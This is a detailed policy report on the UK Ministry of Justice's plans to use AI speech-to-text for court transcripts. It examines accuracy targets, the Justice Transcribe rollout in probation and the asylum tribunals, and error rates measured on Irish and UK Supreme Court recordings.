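Her point about the jury's decision applies to every part of the trial, since juries give no reasons. For someone who left court after testifying, the summing-up is the shortest account of what they missed. Some victims may find it confusing or upsetting, which is a reason to offer an explanation or support with it, and they would receive a transcript only if they asked.

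Mullan's idea would solve only part of the checking problem. Judges can depart from a script, correct themselves or add something after a barrister objects, so the prepared text may not match what the jury heard. Someone would still have to check it against the recording, unless the court released it as the judge's notes rather than as a transcript.

Notes might be enough for the directions on the law, which a judge has good reason to read out exactly. They would be less reliable for the review of the evidence, especially if they were rough. His proposal would work best for a written route to verdict, which MPs had rejected a month earlier. Brown-Fuller withdrew the clause on the basis that the government would continue its existing work.

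### Changes since April

The Victims and Courts Act became law on 29 April 2026 without the transcript amendments, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). But it extends the time victims and their families have to challenge a lenient sentence from 28 days to up to six months, according to the government's *Victims come first in new justice law* (2026). Ministers had chosen the 14-day target for sentencing remarks partly to fit the old limit. Under the new one, a victim could wait several weeks for the remarks and still have time to challenge the sentence.

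The Courts and Tribunals Bill may have a larger effect, because it would allow transcripts of magistrates' court hearings for a fee once those courts record them. Brown-Fuller's Amendment 17 would have given victims a right to these transcripts for free. Sackman said this was unnecessary because the Bill already allows court rules to provide free transcripts to anyone the Secretary of State chooses, but that leaves the decision to a minister.

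The Sentencing Act gives victims a right to free sentencing remarks only in the Crown Court. That limit will matter more if magistrates take on more serious cases, as Mullan said they would under the Bill. A victim whose case moved to a magistrates' court would lose the right unless the minister used the new power or Parliament changed the law. Meijer told the committee in March that free remarks should extend to magistrates' courts too.

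The Bill passed the Commons on 13 October and on 1 December reached report stage in the Lords, where peers consider detailed amendments, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026).

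## The Crown Court study announced in April 2026

Ministers cited the AI study when they rejected wider rights to transcripts, but the Ministry of Justice's press release of 14 April 2026 committed only to having HMCTS find out whether the software can meet the "required accuracy standards" and save time and money. The results are meant to inform national plans for modernising the courts.

The MoJ gave no accuracy threshold and no end date. It did not name the courts taking part or say how many hearings the study would cover. It did not promise to adopt the software if the results are good, or to give victims free transcripts of whole trials.

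It is also unclear whether HMCTS will run the software live during hearings or on recordings from DARTS. Sackman spoke of "deploying AI in the courtroom", which suggests live use. Using recordings would be simpler, because HMCTS could choose trials that typists have already transcribed and compare the software's transcripts with theirs without affecting anyone's case. A live test would show more about practical problems, such as what staff do when the software fails halfway through a witness's evidence.

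### The accuracy standard

Sackman had given an accuracy target for AI a year earlier. In April 2025 Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary, told Sir David Davis that the government hoped to find an AI model with "the requisite level of accuracy", The Justice Gap reported. The next day an MP asked in writing what that level was. Sackman replied that the contracts require suppliers to produce transcripts that are 99.5 per cent accurate, and that the MoJ was "targeting a similar level of accuracy" from AI.

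If this means the share of words transcribed correctly, it allows one mistake in every 200 words. At 180 words a minute, 20 minutes of sentencing remarks could contain 18 mistakes and a ten-day trial 2,700. Sackman did not explain how the MoJ measures accuracy or how close "similar" has to be. Even a score of 99 per cent would double the number of mistakes.

A lot also depends on whether the target applies to the software's draft or to the transcript after a person has corrected it. A draft that reached 99.5 per cent unaided might need little further work. If a person corrects every draft against the recording, a much weaker draft could still lead to an acceptable transcript, but someone has to pay for the checking. If checking took two hours for each hour in court, at the current typing rate of £30 an hour, the ten-day trial would cost £3,000 before VAT, plus the cost of the software, instead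 of £7,500. That is a large saving, but many victims still could not afford the transcript. It looks more likely that a person will correct each draft, because Sackman said in the written answer *Criminal Proceedings* (January 2026) that any wider use of AI transcripts would need human review.

A typed transcript that only just meets the contract has as many mistakes as the software would be allowed under a 99.5 per cent standard. Before HMCTS could use it as the correct version for testing the software, someone would have to check it against the recording again.

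The study needs a wide range of courtrooms and speakers more than it needs many hours of audio. Ten hours contain about 108,000 words, which would be enough to measure an error rate of 0.5 per cent to within about 0.04 percentage points if errors occurred at random. But errors tend to cluster, because one bad microphone or mumbling witness can cause mistakes throughout an afternoon. Good results from a single modern courtroom would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy in others.

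### What victims can order now

Ministers were already describing the study as under way in April 2026. Baroness Levitt told the Lords on 15 April that the government was undertaking it, according to Westminster Brief, and Sackman told a Commons committee on 23 April that "we have initiated an AI study". Neither gave a start date. Some accounts date the trial to May, probably because much of the comment appeared that month. Brian Thornton, a senior lecturer in journalism at Winchester University, wrote about it in The Conversation, and The Justice Gap's *Government plans to use AI to make court transcripts* summarised his article.

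Victims cannot order an AI transcript yet. They still have to use form EX107 and the existing transcription companies.

It is also somewhat unclear whether AI transcripts would be free. On the day of the announcement, the Law Gazette reported that the MoJ had said victims would receive machine-generated transcripts for free if the scheme succeeded. *His Majesty's Courts & Tribunals Service to trial Justice Transcribe service* (So, 2026), an article for Canadian Lawyer, repeated this and extended it to the whole UK, although the MoJ runs the courts only in England and Wales.

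The press release contains no such promise. An official may have told the Gazette more than the MoJ put in writing, or someone may have confused this policy with another in the same press release, free sentencing remarks from spring 2027. Victims will get those remarks free even if the software fails. But five weeks later, Sackman said in the written answer *Sexual Offences* (2026) that the government did not "at this stage" plan to extend free provision to other kinds of transcript. An MP had asked about free copies of the judge's remarks for complainants in sexual assault cases that end in acquittal.

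### From the earlier pilot to the announcement

The idea of automatic court transcripts is about a decade old. According to a comment piece in the Law Gazette, the original aim was to produce rough transcripts "good enough" for data analysis, but victims need something better.

The last Conservative government piloted speech-to-text software and found that it "was not accurate enough", as Mahmood put it in her reply to Davis. Mike Freer, then a justice minister, had said the same in 2023. Mahmood gave no error rate, so her answer does not show how far the software fell short or how much more accurate a new tool would have to be.

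Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, which is a good reason to test it again, but the Labour government was slow to commit itself. In June 2025 Sackman told Parliament that the MoJ was continuing to "explore the potential" of AI for transcripts, and in March 2026 she still described the work as exploration.

Sackman's answers in January 2026 make it hard to tell when work on the criminal courts began. On 20 January, in another answer entitled *Criminal Proceedings*, she said HMCTS was piloting how automated transcription could be used across all courts and tribunals, "including criminal courts". Three days later, in reply to a question about appeals, she described only a pilot to help asylum judges prepare their decisions. The "new study" announced in April could therefore be a new project or a public name for work HMCTS had already started.

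The government asked Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, to review the criminal courts. The second part of his *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026), published on 4 February, contains 135 recommendations for making the Crown Court more efficient, by the Law Gazette's count. Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* reported that he saw potential in AI tools to create accurate transcripts sooner and at lower cost. New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) described the April study as one of his recommendations.

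Leveson's report probably strengthened the case for the study rather than prompting it, since Sackman had told Parliament about the HMCTS pilots two weeks before he published it. Transcription was also not among the government's first priorities from the report. When David Lammy, the justice secretary, announced the initial measures in a written statement on 24 February, he included an AI tool for scheduling hearings but did not mention AI transcription (Lammy, 2026).

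An MP then asked how much time the courts would save by using AI to transcribe hearings. Sackman answered on 9 March that the MoJ had published no estimate (*HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, 2026). She said the main reason for transcribing hearings was to make justice more open, and that decisions on wider use would depend on an evaluation of efficiency, quality and users' experience.

Jake Richards sounded more doubtful in the debate on 23 March. When Steve Barclay warned him against letting the perfect become the enemy of the good, Richards replied that "it is paramount that court transcripts are perfect", according to Parallel Parliament's *Court and Tribunal Transcripts Debate* (2026). The MoJ's contracts with its own suppliers allow for errors, and neither software nor typists would ever meet a standard of perfection.

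Richards's stronger arguments were that current technology could not safely automate anonymisation, and that errors can seriously damage confidence in the courts because lawyers may use transcripts in appeals and journalists may report from them. Yet he finished by saying that advances in AI transcription could make transcripts faster and cheaper to produce while keeping them accurate.

The announcement three weeks later, on the eve of the Lords debate on transcripts, was therefore a smaller change than it seemed. The government had agreed to study whether the software was accurate enough for criminal trials, but had still not accepted that it was.

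### Reactions

The Victims' Commissioner, Claire Waxman, welcomed the study because transcripts help victims understand what happened in court and go over it in their own time. She also asked the government to ensure that victims and families always get a clear explanation of the sentence when the judge passes it. This would not depend on the software and would help people who never order a transcript.

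Lawyers were supportive but wanted to know how HMCTS would carry out the research. Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, told New Law Journal that faster and cheaper transcripts would benefit everyone with an interest in a case, "provided they are accurate". She expected the study to look at how to verify accuracy and protect sensitive material, such as recordings of closed proceedings, from which a judge may exclude the public or some of the parties.

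Her second point becomes more important if the courts transcribe every hearing automatically. At present nobody types up a closed session unless someone with permission orders it. Routine transcription would create a searchable text of each one, and HMCTS would have to keep it secure. Transcribing only on request would avoid most of this risk, but victims would still have to wait.

Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for the research to cover fairness, confidentiality and staff training as well as accuracy. He cited a February 2026 report on AI transcription by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. A single average error rate could hide unfairness. If the software made more mistakes with some accents than others, witnesses with those accents would have a less reliable record of their evidence.

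Dixon also wanted the courts to keep the audio so that people could check transcripts against it. DARTS already makes this possible in the Crown Court.

Thornton was the most sceptical. According to The Justice Gap, he expected the software to make mistakes with names, places and expert witnesses' technical language, and he worried even more about hallucination. HMCTS can test how well the software handles names and technical terms only if it counts those errors separately from the overall error rate.

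He also compared AI transcription with DNA evidence, which its supporters once presented as flawless, and with the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition, which wrongly identified Shaun Thompson as a suspect. These examples are a fair warning against trusting new technology too early. Transcripts are easier to check than DNA results, because listening to a recording requires no laboratory, but the greater danger is that nobody will check them against the recording because the text reads well and contains no obvious errors.

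### Progress since April

The MoJ does not appear to have published the study's design, interim findings or results as of early December 2026. Most information about the study since the announcement has come from ministers' answers in Parliament.

Those answers suggest a wider study than the one described in the MoJ's press release, which mentioned accuracy, time and cost. On 23 April, in the committee debate on magistrates' courts, Sackman said that the ability of AI to help with redaction "has to be properly studied, which is why we have initiated an AI study", according to TheyWorkForYou. Baroness Brinton had also understood the study to include redaction when she decided not to press her amendment.

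Redaction would make the study much more demanding. Software has to recognise the words to transcribe a sentence, but to redact it properly, it would also have to identify which facts a judge has restricted and spot indirect clues to someone's identity. A tool could transcribe well but redact badly, in which case transcripts would be cheaper to type but a person would still need to prepare them for release.

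Sackman told the same committee that accuracy matters to the courts because she did not want judges to spend a lot of time reviewing transcripts when they could be running trials. The study ought therefore to measure how much time judges spend on this review. If software halved the price of typing but judges had to read each transcript more carefully, victims might pay less while the courts lost hearing time.

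On 28 April Sackman told the committee that the government should make transcripts free or cheap where they "add value for the public and victims", as TheyWorkForYou records. She had just argued that transcripts of summings-up and bail hearings would add little. A successful study might therefore lead to free copies of some parts of a trial and not others. In her May answer she called the work a feasibility study that would provide evidence for "future decisions", which suggests that the government will want to decide more before it changes the service.

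By 30 June she sounded more optimistic. According to Westminster Brief, she told MPs that the MoJ was "progressing at pace" with AI, which would be "a game changer in the years to come". She reported no results and did not say when to expect any.

The government published its full response to Leveson on 12 October. It accepted the overwhelming majority of his 180 recommendations across both parts of the review, at least in principle, according to the Ministry of Justice's press release, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026). The release covers video hearings from police stations, new case coordinators and more court broadcasting but does not mention the transcription study, perhaps only because there was nothing new to announce.

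The published evidence on Justice Transcribe comes from outside the Crown Court. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* lists the courts project as a pilot, but the early results it describes are from the asylum tribunal. The National Audit Office's October case study, *Productivity improvement*, is about probation officers.

Separately from the MoJ's study, the Crown Court allowed six barristers in September 2026 to record proceedings instead of taking notes by hand (Rose, 2026, *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*, on the news site Legal Futures). The court acknowledged that this was "something of a leap into uncharted territory". The recordings replace the barristers' own notes, so a victim in the same case would presumably still have to order the official transcript.

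## Justice Transcribe in probation and asylum tribunals

By 14 September 2026, probation officers in England and Wales had used Justice Transcribe to summarise more than 1.5 million meetings. They like the software and say it saves time. Asylum judges across the country had a similar tool called Judicial Transcribe. The MoJ does not appear to have published an error rate for either tool, and both groups need something much less exact than a transcript.

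### From a supervision meeting to a case note

Probation officers supervise people who are serving community sentences or have been released from prison under conditions. They write notes on their meetings with each person, and colleagues may later use these notes to judge how dangerous that person is. Leaving out a remark about a new girlfriend or a lost job can therefore affect that judgement.

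With Justice Transcribe, the officer records the conversation. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a web page about the department's AI projects, the software then transcribes the recording, summarises it and arranges the summary as a case record. The officer corrects the draft, a step the ministry describes most clearly in its account of a related pilot, in which staff "review and refine" the notes.

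The software can make mistakes in both transcribing and summarising. If a man says he has not been drinking and the software misses the "not", the summary may report a relapse. An officer who was in the room will probably notice the error. Omissions are harder to catch, because a summary that leaves out a passing remark still reads well, and the officer has to remember the remark to notice that it is missing.

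The Explorer does not name the models that Justice Transcribe uses. The MoJ calls the tool "in-house", but it may have built the application around other companies' models. In June 2025 the Ministry of Justice (2025) said of its AI work in general that it had partnered with "leading companies" for secure access to large language models. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, names the company that designed the search function in probation's case management system but describes Justice Transcribe only as in-house.

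Public bodies use the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to explain how a tool works and how staff oversee it. The Explorer lists the records for Justice Transcribe and Judicial Transcribe as "in progress", although both tools are already in national use.

Until the MoJ publishes these details, outsiders cannot tell whether accuracy tests of other speech recognition systems are a fair guide to this one, or when the MoJ changes the model. A new version could be better on average but worse with some accents, so a good result in the Crown Court study would apply only to the version HMCTS tested.

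### The pilots and the rollout

In February 2025 the government was still exploring whether AI could take notes in probation meetings. By June it was running pilots in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales. Jim Barton, the official in charge of the wider probation reforms, told the Public Accounts Committee that the aim was to give officers a tool that "genuinely sings in their hands". According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the developers worked alongside officers in probation offices and changed the tool in response to their comments.

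The results were good, but the MoJ has reported them inconsistently. Its *Speech AI* page gives a 75 per cent reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5, while its *AI in Action* page puts the reduction at 50 per cent. An officer who used to spend 20 minutes writing up a meeting would save 15 minutes by the first figure and 10 by the second. The two figures may come from different stages of the pilots, but neither page explains how the MoJ measured the time or how many officers took part.

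One officer in the pilots saw ten people in a day and, for the first time, finished all the notes before going home. Previously, the officer would have spent the whole next morning catching up. But the officer left at 8pm, and someone checking a tenth summary at the end of such a long day could easily miss what it leaves out.

The tool then spread quickly. In *Probation*, a written answer to an MP on 20 October, Richards (2025) said that early feedback and evaluations were positive and that the findings would inform decisions about wider use. Within three days, David Lammy had said that a thousand officers would get the tool (So, 2025, *UK justice ministry to implement AI-powered transcription tool for offender conversations*). By 1 December the prison and probation service had decided on a national rollout, which it carried out in February and March 2026. The MoJ does not appear to have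 published the evaluations Richards mentioned.

This decision was defensible for probation because the service was badly short of staff, officers wanted to keep the tool, and they could correct its drafts. Using the software for court transcripts would need stronger evidence, because few of their readers could correct mistakes.

### Meetings counted and hours estimated

The MoJ estimates, rather than measures, the time that probation officers save by summarising meetings with the tool. It multiplies the number of meetings summarised by around ten minutes, the saving per meeting that probation officials assume. In the February edition of *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), the MoJ called the result "an illustrative estimate only" and warned that the calculation ignored differences in the length of meetings and the quality of summaries.

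The table combines the counts from that edition, the June and August editions and the Explorer. The counts are rounded, so the weekly averages are approximate.

| Total up to | Meetings summarised | Hours saved at ten minutes each | Average meetings a week since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | 150,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 (since 7 October 2025) |
| 2 June 2026 | 800,000 | 133,000 | 41,000 |
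| 29 July 2026 | 1,200,000 | 200,000 | 49,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | 1,500,000 | 250,000 | 45,000 |

Use grew about fivefold after the national rollout and then levelled off, with a small fall at the end that summer holidays may explain. The August edition of *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) lists the 1.2 million meetings twice, as meetings summarised and as meetings transcribed, with 200,000 hours under each. These are the same hours, so adding the two figures would double-count them.

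More than 12,000 officers have the tool, and they use it in 45,000 meetings a week. That is a little under four meetings each on average, which saves less than 40 minutes a week at ten minutes a meeting. Jo Farrar, the MoJ's most senior civil servant, told the Public Accounts Committee that, "anecdotally", officers in Chatham had reported to her that it saved them up to a day a week. At ten minutes a meeting, an officer would need about 44 meetings to save a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. Some officers may use it that often or save more time per meeting, but the average officer saves far less than a day.

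The best-known figure, 450,000 hours saved a year, is a forecast. The MoJ's *Justice Transcribe Data* (June 2026) describes it as a modelled estimate based on assumptions about how many staff would use the tool, how often, and how much time they would save. If the model assumes a saving of ten minutes a meeting, officers would have to summarise 2.7 million meetings a year, or about 52,000 a week, to reach that total. At last summer's pace, they would summarise between 2.3 and 2.6 million a year, so usage is already close to the forecast level and the main doubt is whether each meeting saves ten minutes. If the saving is five minutes, the total falls to 225,000 hours.

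Even the full 450,000 hours would help only modestly, since they equal roughly the annual work of 280 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each. Tristan Osborne, a member of the committee, put the service's capacity gap at 3,100 to 3,900 staff.

Some public statements have been less careful than the data releases. Lammy said the rollout would save "thousands of days" of staff time, according to Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026). Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised* noted that the MoJ also reported more than 160,000 hours saved from over a million uses. That total is what a million meetings come to at ten minutes each, although it sounds like a measurement.

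The ten-minute figure may also leave out work that the software creates. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note that careful checking takes time and that a tool can move work from one person to another. When Hertfordshire police tried using language models to write witness statements, the officers taking the statements had less work, but disclosure officers and prosecutors had more because they had to disclose every version the officers had produced.

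The same paper questions whether less note-taking leads to better supervision. Farrar said the tool lets officers keep eye contact with the people they supervise, but McClory-Tiarks and colleagues suggest that taking notes by hand might itself help build a relationship. Farrar's explanation seems more likely for an officer who used to type during meetings, but counting how often officers use the tool cannot show which view is correct.

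### What the National Audit Office found

The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, published its case study of Justice Transcribe on 14 October 2026. It wrote the study as a practical example for other public bodies that want to become more productive. Its lessons include involving frontline staff, testing a tool before using it more widely and acting on feedback, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

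Staff told the National Audit Office (NAO) that they spent less time writing notes, produced better records and engaged more effectively with the people they supervised. The study gives the 450,000 hours as an estimate. It is useful independent support for the Ministry of Justice's account of how it introduced the tool, but the NAO's summary of the study gives no error rate for the tool's transcripts or summaries.

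The closest thing to a published measure of quality is the rating officers give in the app. By 2 June they had submitted more than 63,000 reviews, about one for every 13 meetings, averaging 4.7 stars out of 5. The MoJ warned that the reviews were voluntary and might not represent all users. High ratings are also weak evidence of accuracy, because officers would not lower their rating for an omission they did not notice.

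Staff could still be right that their records have improved. Without the tool, a busy officer might write up a meeting from memory the next morning and forget much of it. A summary with a few mistakes could easily be better than that. The standard is much higher for software in the Crown Court, where the alternative is a professional typist working from a recording.

In an overview of the department on 3 December, the National Audit Office (NAO) confirmed that the Ministry of Justice had rolled out Justice Transcribe throughout the Probation Service. According to the NAO's *Ministry of Justice 2025-26* (2026), the tool is meant to reduce the time staff spend writing up meeting notes.

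### The asylum tribunals

The Immigration and Asylum Chamber hears appeals against Home Office decisions, such as refusing asylum. A judge listens to the evidence, often through an interpreter, and then gives a decision with reasons. Judicial Transcribe turns what people say at the hearing into case notes as they speak, so the judge does not have to write everything down. According to the Explorer, it covers oral decisions, evidence and arguments.

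HMCTS finished its first test in the chamber at the start of 2025. A year later Sackman told Parliament that the test had "evidenced strong accuracy" and potential gains in efficiency. She gave no figures and did not say how many hearings the test included. The Ministry of Justice's *Our Work* calls the transcription "accurate" and reports that judges prepared their decisions faster, but it also gives no figures.

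"Strong" could describe a wide range of accuracy. A judge might be happy with notes in which 95 per cent of the words were right, but the Crown Court contracts allow only a tenth as many mistakes.

It is also unclear what kind of speech HMCTS tested. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that HMCTS said the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate. This is a much narrower and easier use than the one in the Explorer. A judge dictating alone can speak clearly into a microphone, repeat a sentence and correct the text straight away, unlike a nervous witness arguing with a barrister. If "strong accuracy" refers to dictation, we can infer very little from it about how the software would handle cross-examination.

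By January 2026 HMCTS was running a further pilot there as part of one of the government's 15 "AI Exemplar" projects. The MoJ has since extended Judicial Transcribe to the whole chamber after what it calls "successful pilots", but the Explorer gives no criteria for success.

Sackman had said that HMCTS would need proper human review of AI transcripts and a decision on their evidential status (the weight a court gives them as proof of what people said) before providing them more widely. The Explorer's entry on Judicial Transcribe mentions neither. HMCTS may see the tool's output as the judge's working notes, and so could say that those conditions do not yet apply.

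The change of name also makes it unclear whether the tribunal test measured the same software that HMCTS is now studying. The MoJ's earlier page called the tribunal tool Justice Transcribe, the name the ministry also used for the software in the Crown Court study. The Explorer lists Justice Transcribe and Judicial Transcribe separately and has no information on whether they use the same models.

### The experts' objections

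Eastern Eye reported concerns from AI experts and barristers, mainly about Microsoft's chatbot Copilot rather than Justice Transcribe. Immigration judges have had training in a restricted version of Copilot and may use it to summarise the parties' documents, build timelines and list the issues in dispute. They can put those lists into a template for the decision. The critics say current models are unreliable and need close monitoring before the courts use them widely.

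Judges must not use AI to analyse the evidence, and they remain responsible for their decisions. But they may use it to compare a decision with summaries of the evidence and arguments and to point out anything they have missed, although this is close to analysis.

HMCTS replied that its tool transcribes dictated decisions and is not used to weigh evidence. This is a reasonable defence of transcription software, but it does not address the criticism of Copilot.

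The objections still matter for transcription, because a judge could use both tools on the same case. If the software misheard a date and the judge gave the notes to a chatbot, the summary would probably repeat the mistake. Asylum appeals often depend on whether the judge believes the appellant, and a wrong date can look like a change in the appellant's account.

The judge heard the original answer and has to give a decision within two weeks, so he or she has a good chance of catching such a mistake, but a heavy workload reduces that chance. The backlog has reached 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the figure a year earlier, and a judge who hears several similar accounts in a week may not remember which appellant gave which date.

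### The pre-sentence report pilot

The MoJ is also testing its note-taking software for pre-sentence reports, which probation staff write to help a judge or magistrates choose a sentence. The Explorer describes the tool as "now being piloted in courts", so this project is easy to confuse with the transcript study.

In this pilot, a probation practitioner records an interview with the defendant, and the software drafts notes of it. The practitioner corrects the notes and uses them as one of several sources for the report. The software does not record the hearing, and no victim receives a transcript.

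The MoJ plans to assess whether the tool saves time, makes reports better and more consistent, and contributes to better-informed sentencing. A good result would support using it for more interviews, but it would not show that the software can transcribe a trial. This pilot has no published transparency record yet either.

Mistakes could be more serious in interview notes for a pre-sentence report than in notes of routine supervision. If the notes leave out a defendant's expression of remorse, the report may too, and the sentence could be longer as a result. However, the practitioner who conducted the interview could notice the omission, as could the defence, which normally sees the report before sentencing.

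### How far this evidence applies to Crown Court transcripts

The use of Justice Transcribe in probation shows that the MoJ can build a tool staff want to use and run it on a large scale. The software handles more than 40,000 meetings a week, so the volume of audio in the Crown Court is unlikely to make it fail.

The time saved in probation cannot be used to predict the saving on court transcripts. Probation officers never typed out their meetings word for word, so the ten minutes they saved came from writing a short note. The saving on a court transcript would depend on how long it takes to correct the draft, and neither the probation figures nor the tribunal test provides an estimate of that.

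Evidence about quality in probation applies only partly to court transcripts, because a summary can be accurate despite many transcription errors. A half-hour meeting might contain 5,400 words, of which the probation officer may need only a few hundred. If a man mentions his new job three times and the software gets one mention wrong, the summary will probably still be right. But in cross-examination, a witness may answer the most important question of the trial with a single "no". If the software misses it, the rest of the transcript may not correct the error.

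The software also has fewer voices to tell apart in a supervision meeting, which usually involves two people. A trial has a judge, at least two barristers and a series of witnesses, and a transcript that attributes a barrister's suggestion to the witness can reverse the meaning of the evidence.

The greatest difference is that the officers and judges who read the drafts were present and can check them against their own memory. Julie's family missed much of the trial they wanted to read about, and Juliana Terlizzi remembered little of hers. Readers like them could not correct a draft from memory, so someone else would have to check it against the recording.

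If the MoJ keeps both the drafts from the tools it already runs and the officers' final notes, it could count how often officers change a fact rather than just the wording. The count would miss errors that officers overlooked, so the MoJ would also need people to check a sample against the audio, where it still has the recordings and may lawfully use them.

The tribunal test could be even more useful, depending on what it covered. Sentencing remarks are a lot like dictated decisions, because in both one judge speaks formally and at length, often from notes. If HMCTS found that the software transcribed dictated decisions almost perfectly, that would be a good reason to try it first on sentencing remarks, but not to trust it with a whole trial.

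## Accuracy measured on Irish and UK Supreme Court recordings

Two groups outside the Ministry of Justice have published error rates for speech recognition on court recordings. Ireland's Courts Service reported 2.2 per cent on hearings from across the country. A team led by University of Surrey researchers reported 11.6 per cent on UK Supreme Court hearings, using software from 2022. The ministry's contracts allow its typists an error rate of up to 0.5 per cent.

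### The Irish test

Ireland's Courts Service tested a €170,000 system called the DAR AI Assistant, which transcribes digital audio recordings (DAR). Officials worried that strong accents and local expressions would cause errors, so they used audio from courthouses nationwide. According to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026), the system made 585 word errors in more than 30,000 manually checked words.

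The service reported this as a word error rate of 2.2 per cent, but 585 errors in 30,000 words is 1.95 per cent, and a longer sample would make the rate lower still. A rate of 2.2 per cent would require a sample of about 26,600 words. TheStory.ie does not explain the difference.

The service may have averaged the error rates of the individual recordings. Suppose the testers found 300 errors in 20,000 words of clear audio (1.5 per cent) and 285 in 10,000 words of poor audio (2.85 per cent). The overall rate would be 585 errors in 30,000 words, or 1.95 per cent, but the average of the two rates would be 2.2 per cent. This explanation is only a guess, and the higher figure is safer to use.

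The service's own example of a job for the assistant is finding one exchange in a five-hour sitting. At 150 words a minute, the transcript of that sitting would contain:

$$5 \times 60 \times 150 = 45{,}000 \text{ words}$$

$$45{,}000 \times 0.022 = 990 \text{ errors}$$

That is one error every 18 seconds. An error rate of 1.95 per cent would mean about 880 errors, and a typist who only just met the MoJ's contract would make 225.

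The testers found that poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents. This is plausible, but 30,000 words is only three hours and 20 minutes of speech at 150 words a minute. Divided evenly among ten courthouses, that would be 20 minutes each, so all the evidence about an accent might come from one or two people. TheStory.ie gives no separate error rates for accents or for good and bad audio.

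The service does not intend the assistant to replace its outside transcription companies. Only judges and staff will have access to it. They will use it to search recordings, and the service will tell them to check the text against the audio before relying on it. Hundreds of errors matter much less in a search. Someone looking for evidence about a hammer can find the passage and listen to it if the software gets the word right just once.

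A controlled deployment was due in September and October 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*. A separate project is improving the sound in courtrooms, and the Courts Service can also add custom dictionaries of local words to the software.

The Courts Service said in the Irish Examiner's *'A powerful tool'* that several trials of AI tools had gone no further because their accuracy, completeness or risk was unacceptable, and that the recording assistant had been the most successful. One tool it has not deployed was for anonymising judgments. This is discouraging for the English study, which ministers say will also look at redaction. A trial transcript would probably be harder to anonymise than a judgment, which is polished text.

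### The Surrey system

In *Better Transcription of UK Supreme Court Hearings*, Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2022) started with Amazon Transcribe, a general-purpose commercial service, and found that it had trouble with the way barristers talk. Barristers pronounce "my lady" as "mee-lady", which the software transcribed as "melody". It also transcribed "financial order" as "five natural".

*Employing AI for Better Access to Justice* (Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the project, adds that the legal term "inherent vice" consistently came out as the more familiar "in your advice".

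The researchers therefore changed which words the software expected. They gave it the text of 43 Supreme Court judgments, along with hearing transcripts that legal editors had corrected against the recordings. They also made a list of pairs of words that occur together more often than chance would predict, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

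The top of the fraction is how often the two words appear side by side, and the bottom is how often they would do so by chance. If "inherent" were one word in 10,000 and "vice" one in 20,000, they would appear together by chance once in 200 million words. The phrase therefore gets a very high score in a legal text that contains it several times. A second list contained the names of judges, courts and cases, and references to sections of Acts.

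All of this training material was text, so the software learned nothing new about how a courtroom sounds. Saadany and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not deal with background noise or people talking over each other.

The systems were tested on about 12 hours of audio from two cases. The table gives the word error rates in per cent, using the better of the two adapted language models. It excludes results with the extra word lists, which did not lower the average further.

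| System | First case | Second case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe | 8.7 | 16.2 | 12.3 |
| Whisper, OpenAI's free model | 9.6 | 15.3 | 12.4 |
| Amazon Transcribe, adapted | 7.9 | 15.5 | 11.6 |

In the university's press release, *Justice is being lost in translation*, Gould (2025) says the system reduced errors "by up to 9%". This is the proportional reduction in the first case, where the error rate fell from 8.7 to 7.9 per cent. Across both cases the reduction was under 6 per cent, and in the second case Whisper did slightly better without any legal training. In a 45,000-word sitting, the adaptation would reduce the number of errors from about 5,500 to about 5,200.

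The number of errors differed much more between the cases than between the systems. The adapted system made nearly twice as many errors in the second case as in the first, although both came from the same court. A test on two Crown Court trials could therefore give a very misleading average.

The adapted system did better on some legal terms. It got 84 per cent of judges' names and titles right, against 66 per cent for the original Amazon system and 77 per cent for Whisper. It was also the best at references to legislation, with 97 per cent. But Whisper got 85 per cent of case names right, against 71 per cent for the adapted system, so a court would need to check which kinds of mistake a custom vocabulary removes.

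The 2025 paper repeats the error rates from 2022, so they are a poor guide to current software. Comparing the Irish and Surrey results does not show how much the technology has improved either, because the testers used different recordings and may have counted errors differently.

### Linking hearings to judgments

The Surrey researchers wanted a transcript mainly to find the right part of a video. Their second program divides a judgment into blocks of three numbered paragraphs and converts each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also converts passages of the hearing into embeddings, then looks for passages whose embeddings are close to the block's. Someone reading the judgment can click on a paragraph and watch the related argument.

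The best version scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its links that were right with the share of the right links it found. The score is approximate because law students decided which links were right, and they agreed with each other on only 73 per cent of them.

Gould reports that a legal expert needed 15 hours to find ten links unaided but checked 220 in three hours with the tool. The two tasks are not quite equivalent, because checking a suggested link is easier than finding one, but the tool still clearly saves a lot of searching. It also worked well enough with an imperfect transcript.

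To build it, the researchers left out passages shorter than 50 tokens (words or parts of words), because most were interjections or remarks about page numbers. In a criminal trial, this rule would remove many witnesses' answers.

### Accents and sound quality

A Supreme Court hearing is easier to transcribe than a jury trial in several ways. It has no witnesses or jury, and the barristers and judges are used to speaking in court. Saadany and colleagues described the speakers as mostly a homogeneous group and planned to test a wider range of accents. Crown Court witnesses have many different accents and may never have spoken in public before.

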